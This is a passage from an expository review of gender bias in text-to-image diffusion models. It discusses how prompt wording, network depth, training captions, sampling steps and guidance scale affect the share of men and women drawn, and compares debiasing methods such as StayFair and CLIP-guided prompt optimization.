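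Telling a model to avoid stereotypes can also make its pictures less varied. Choi and colleagues added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas, and the difference between groups fell by 25% to 35% in the three models they tested. The pictures for each group became more varied in FLUX.2 Pro but more alike in GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, where concentration rose by 10% and 19%. GPT Image-1, which had drawn clearly different cars for men and women, drew nearly the same car for both after the words were added.

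## How depth, training data and sampling settings change bias

Audits of released models cannot isolate the effect of size. For *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues trained their own small image generators of varying depth. Deeper generators drew the majority group more often than it appears in the training images. This did not happen with a shallow generator that had about as many parameters as the deepest one, which suggests that a denoiser's shape can affect bias independently of its parameter count.

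### Why depth might favour the majority

Hakemi and colleagues treat a trained denoiser as a kind of memory. They picture a landscape E in which low points correspond to images like those in the training data and high points to noise. Denoising moves a noisy image x downhill:

τ · dx/dt = −∇E(x)

A valley may hold a single training image or a blend of several. The team compares this to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item from the most similar stored ones. In a soft version of the method, stored item x_i influences the answer for a new item q in proportion to exp(−‖q − x_i‖²/τ). As τ increases, the answer goes from depending on only the closest items to depending on many.

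According to this argument, deeper encoders form more abstract representations, which keep broad features and drop the details that distinguish one photograph from another. This smooths the landscape, so neighbouring valleys merge. A picture generated from a merged valley then usually belongs to whichever group had more images in that valley.

A simple calculation shows how this could enlarge a small majority. Women appear in 58.3% of the images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. If each generated person had the same sex as the person in one randomly chosen training image, 58.3% would be women. If each had the majority sex among three randomly chosen images, 62.4% would be women, and with eleven images the share would be 71.5%.

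The paper supports the argument with two lemmas, and neither holds as stated. The first assumes that each level of abstraction is a contractive map, meaning one that brings points closer together, and concludes that the energy landscape becomes less curved. But a contractive map can increase the curvature. If the energy is E(x) = x² and the map halves every coordinate, so z = x/2, the energy in the new coordinate is 4z², and its second derivative rises from 2 to 8. The lemma also defines the new energy through the inverse of the map, and a smooth map with a smooth inverse keeps every valley separate. Real abstraction has no inverse, since many pictures share one abstract description. A different definition, such as averaging the energy over all those pictures, might support the intuition.

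According to the second lemma, a merged valley strongly favours the majority. This requires the smoothed landscape to approximately match the original between the old low points, but valleys can merge only if smoothing removes the ridges between them. The lemma also places the merged minimum at the point of lowest energy in the region, which may not belong to the majority. For example, if two shallow valleys hold women and one deep valley holds a man, the lowest point is in the man's valley.

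The U-Net's shortcuts, called skip connections, also weaken the link between depth and abstraction, because the final picture never depends on the most abstract features alone. When Hakemi and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 1.5 bypass its middle block completely, the prompts "an actress", "a queen" and "a woman" gave almost the same picture, which they attribute to the less abstract features in the shortcuts. If their theory is right, bypassing the middle block of a deep CelebA model should also bring its share of women back towards 58%. That would test the theory more directly than comparing separately trained networks.

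### What the depth experiment found

The experiment is more convincing than the theory. The team trained generators with two to six encoding blocks on CelebA and made 10,000 pictures for the comparison. Higher LPIPS values mean the pictures look more different from one another.

| Encoding blocks | Women in generated pictures | Points above training data | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% | 1.35 | 22.91 |
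| 2, large version | 59.15% | 0.83 | 23.26 |
| 3 | 60.82% | 2.50 | 23.17 |
| 4 | 62.78% | 4.46 | 25.65 |
| 5 | 69.64% | 11.32 | 28.03 |
| 6 | 71.15% | 12.83 | 29.12 |

With 10,000 pictures, chance in the generation explains differences of about one point, far less than the rise from two blocks to six. Training is a larger source of uncertainty, because two networks of the same depth can produce different shares if they start from different random weights. The paper gives one share per depth with no spread across repeated runs, so the jump of almost seven points between four and five blocks could partly reflect an unusual run.

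A second set of experiments makes chance a less likely explanation. The team trained networks of all five depths on 6s and 9s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed in ratios of 90 to 10, 80 to 20, 70 to 30 and 60 to 40. The two-block networks roughly reproduced each mix, while the deeper ones drew too few of the rarer digit in all four cases. A large two-block network with nearly as many parameters as the six-block one behaved much like the small two-block one.

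These controls rule out parameter count as the sole cause, but adding depth changes more than the number of processing stages. An extra encoding block in a U-Net usually adds a coarser grid, and deeper networks may need a different learning rate or longer training. The ABRA transformers gained depth without shrinking the grid, so the result may not apply to them. The CelebA and MNIST models are also small and take no prompt, so they cannot be used to measure how often a deep text-to-image model would draw a woman for "an engineer".

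The deepest CelebA model generated the fewest men, but its pictures differed most from one another as measured by LPIPS, so fairness and variety may not always decline together. Some of that difference could be variety in faces and backgrounds, though distorted pictures would also raise the score.

### How captions create apparent amplification

In a toy calculation by Hakemi and colleagues, merging neighbouring cells of a grid made a skewed mix more skewed but left an even mix almost unchanged. If real networks behave similarly, depth affects bias only when the training data are already unbalanced. For text-to-image models, the relevant balance is among training images whose captions resemble the prompt.

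Seshadri and colleagues use engineers to show how a mismatch between prompts and training captions can make a model seem to amplify bias. Women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in only 10% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generates. The 25% combines two groups of images. Women make up 40% of the engineers where the caption states the person's sex and 10% where it doesn't. A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" resembles the second group of captions, and the generated pictures have the same 10% share of women as that group.

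The difference arises because people tend to mention a person's sex when it is unusual for the job. Captions mention the sex of 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Captions that say only "mechanic" are therefore paired with pictures of men more often than mechanic captions in general.

In the table, the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrinks as the training captions become more like the prompts. The figures are in percentage points, and the last two columns show two of the four prompts separately.

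| Training captions counted | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of …" | "A portrait photo of …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that name the job | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Without words for sex | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar and without words for sex | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappears. With the strictest selection, the remainder is indistinguishable from zero for the face prompt and for "a photo of … smiling", but not for the portrait prompt or "a photo of … at work". The word "portrait" may have its own associations, which selecting by job title would not remove.

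With training captions as prompts, amplification was near zero (0.68 points), partly because more than half of the captions state the person's sex and the model followed those words 98% of the time. For captions without such words, amplification averaged 2.05 points, which is still small and supports the conclusion that the model mostly reproduces its data.

The calculation leaves out jobs where the training and generated images lean towards opposite sexes, and it cannot separate bias in the denoiser from bias in the text encoder, CLIP, whose training data are not public. Both versions of Stable Diffusion in the study are the same size, but the results suggest that if a bigger denoiser differed only in learning its data better, it would move closer to the share in the matching captions, even when that share is only 10%.

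*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* supports the same view with a much larger count, labelling the apparent sex of almost 200 million people in the 400-million-image collection. A linear fit based only on how often men and women appear with particular words predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The rest could come from wording, the training process or the settings at generation time.

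More training data does not necessarily reduce bias. The same paper cites two studies in which a LAION collection of 2 billion images led to more bias than one of 400 million. One of the studies found stronger skew by sex and race in an open version of CLIP. CLIP models match images with text rather than generate images, but many image generators use CLIP to encode prompts.

### The same model with different sampling settings

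Sampling settings can change the share of men and women in generated pictures without any change to the network. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) varied the guidance scale, the number of denoising steps and the amount of fresh noise that some samplers add during generation. They measured the share of pictures that fit the stereotype or pattern in the data, such as male lawyers.

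With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", increasing the number of sampling steps raised the share of men among the people Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew from 94.9% to 98.7%. The HPSv2 preference score improved at first but soon levelled off, while the share of men kept rising. In one test on coloured digits, where a background colour goes with each digit, changing only the number of steps moved the share of digits that fit this pattern from 46% to 74%.

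The lawyer result depends on an accurate classifier. If the classifier mislabelled about 4% of the men in rough pictures made with few steps, that error would account for the whole difference. The team kept only pictures with a clearly visible face and found that the classifier still recognised sex in real photographs blurred by noise. These checks make the result more credible, though blurred photographs may not look like pictures from an unfinished denoising process.

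An audit that compares model sizes at equal compute would give a small denoiser more sampling steps than a large one, which could make the small model look more biased.

Adding more fresh noise made the pictures fit the pattern more often, although the team had expected the randomness to produce more unusual pictures. Noise mattered only at intermediate stages. In the digit pictures, the background colour was not yet set at the start and was already fixed near the end.

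Exact sampling produces the same mix of pictures with or without fresh noise, so the extra bias has to come from errors in the denoiser or in the step-by-step approximation. Roos and colleagues suggest that most denoising paths lead to the majority, so a random jump is likely to land on one of them. This explanation is incomplete because it leaves out jumps from the majority to the minority. If 90 of 100 paths lead to the majority, a minority path may be nine times as likely to switch, but there are also nine times as many majority paths that could switch the other way, so the two flows would cancel.

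### Why stronger guidance draws more men

Raising the guidance scale increased bias in the models that Roos and colleagues trained on digits and faces. At low scales, some drew the majority less often than it appeared in the data, and at high scales more often. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separate this effect from the rest of a model's bias:

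Total bias = (share at scale w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share)

The first bracket is guidance bias and the second is model bias. Suppose the target is 50% women, and a model draws 40% without guidance and 25% at its usual guidance scale. Its model bias is −10 points and its guidance bias is −15, so 15 of the 25 points come from a setting that users can change.

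Guidance moves the prediction away from what the model would draw without a prompt. In a simplified case where only the person's sex matters, the ratio of women to men at scale w is

R(w) = R_none × (R_prompt / R_none)^w

R_none is the ratio without a prompt, and R_prompt is the ratio with a prompt but no guidance. If 62% of the people are women without a prompt and 55% are women with the prompt for some job, then at w = 4 only 34% are women. Guidance turns the small female majority into a male one because the prompt gave a lower share of women than no prompt did. The formula is too simple to predict the exact size of the shift in a real model, but it does predict that guidance leaves the share unchanged when the two starting shares are equal.

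Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 fit this pattern. In tests on 25 jobs with four wordings each, guidance had no effect when the share of women was 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. Guidance on FLUX.2 increased the share of men in 96% of the tests on jobs that are mostly male in the real world, but increased the share of women in only 40% of the tests on mostly female jobs. This helps explain why audits of released models find too many men even in jobs that women mostly do.

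The team's remedy, StayFair, replaces the empty prompt used for guidance with one shifted towards "male", so the unprompted pictures no longer contain an excess of women. In the table, worst skew is the distance from an equal split at the least favourable of five guidance scales, averaged over 33 jobs.

| Model | Denoiser | Scales tested | Worst skew, ordinary guidance | Worst skew, StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
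| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9B | 2.5–12.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2B | 1.5–7.5 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
| FLUX.2 klein Base | 9B | 1–5 | 44.3 | 36.0 |

Skew rises with size across the three models, but they also differ in training data, text encoder and range of guidance scales. On FLUX.2, the new guidance method removed 8.3 points of skew without changing the model's parameters, compared with a gap of 11.8 points between the smallest and largest models. CLIPScore and two measures of image quality hardly changed. Comparing model sizes at one fixed guidance scale therefore risks mistaking bias caused by guidance for an effect of size.

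### Reducing bias at constant size

Developers can also reduce bias by changing the training data, fine-tuning the model or altering the prompt. Studies measure bias differently, so their results can't be used to rank these methods, but the methods clearly have different drawbacks.

Changing the training data addresses the most likely source of the skew. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes two cheaper alternatives to retraining from scratch: fine-tuning on less biased synthetic images or on a small balanced set. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble real prompts. That could reduce the mismatch they found, but if most of the mechanics whose captions don't mention gender are men, rewriting the captions would leave the images as unbalanced as before.

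Fine-tuning requires computation once and adds none when the model generates each picture, but it may correct the gender balance at only one guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and another with edited cross-attention layers, both adjusted at a scale of 7.5. When they changed the scale, the share of women varied by 19.3 points in the fine-tuned model and 13.2 in the edited one. StayFair, which corrects the guidance, cut these ranges to 9.4 and 7.6 points and worked better than fitting the methods at several scales.

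Tuning hard against bias can also damage the pictures. *AutoDebias* (2025) alternates steps that reduce bias with reconstruction steps that preserve what the model already draws well. Its best version used three reconstruction steps for each debiasing step and had a bias rate of 20.4%. Without reconstruction, the rate was 27.9% and the pictures were worse, so the reconstruction steps helped with both bias and quality. The choice of CLIP model as judge had an even larger effect, with bias rates of 32% to 33% for two standard versions and 20.4% for one trained to distinguish finer details.

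Adding a person's sex or race to the prompt, as PreciseDebias does, is the easiest method to apply because it doesn't require access to the model's parameters. But naming one attribute can change another in the generated images.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes a newer method that adjusts the encoded prompt while the picture is being generated. The method assigns each picture a target, such as "a male person" or "a female person", so that the whole set matches a chosen split. At selected steps, it estimates the finished picture from the noisy latent and uses CLIP to compare that estimate with the target and the opposite description. It then changes the encoded prompt to bring the picture closer to the target, with penalties for losing the original subject or moving too far from the original prompt.

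In tests on six jobs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, this method lowered a measure of gender imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26. A separate classifier, FairFace, labelled the people, so the method could not succeed merely by exploiting CLIP's mistakes. Kim, Kim and Baik report image quality competitive with other methods. The method adds computation to every picture, because each adjustment decodes an unfinished image, runs CLIP and calculates a new prompt change. Early adjustments changed the whole composition, while later ones mostly affected details. This agrees with the finding that the digit models settle the background colour before the end.

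These methods can overcorrect. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports fairer pictures of nurses and firefighters with little or no loss of quality, but its pictures of chief executives showed a new bias. A correction strong enough for one job may be too strong for another, so developers have to check the demographic shares for each job.

The automatic scores used to check for lost quality may favour stereotypes. *DebFilter* (2026) changes the apparent sex of people in generated pictures and then compares CLIPScores. Pictures changed to show women matched a prompt such as "A female sheriff" better than one that did not mention sex, while pictures that still showed men matched the neutral prompt best. The paper treats this as evidence that the method keeps the original meaning. However, it also means that a set with more female sheriffs could get a lower CLIPScore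 on the neutral prompt even if every picture showed a sheriff well.

This problem extends beyond evaluation, because developers also use reward models to filter training data, tune generators and screen finished pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes these uses and links the models to stereotypes and a collapse in demographic diversity. A developer could therefore balance the training images and then lose that balance when a reward model guides the final tuning.
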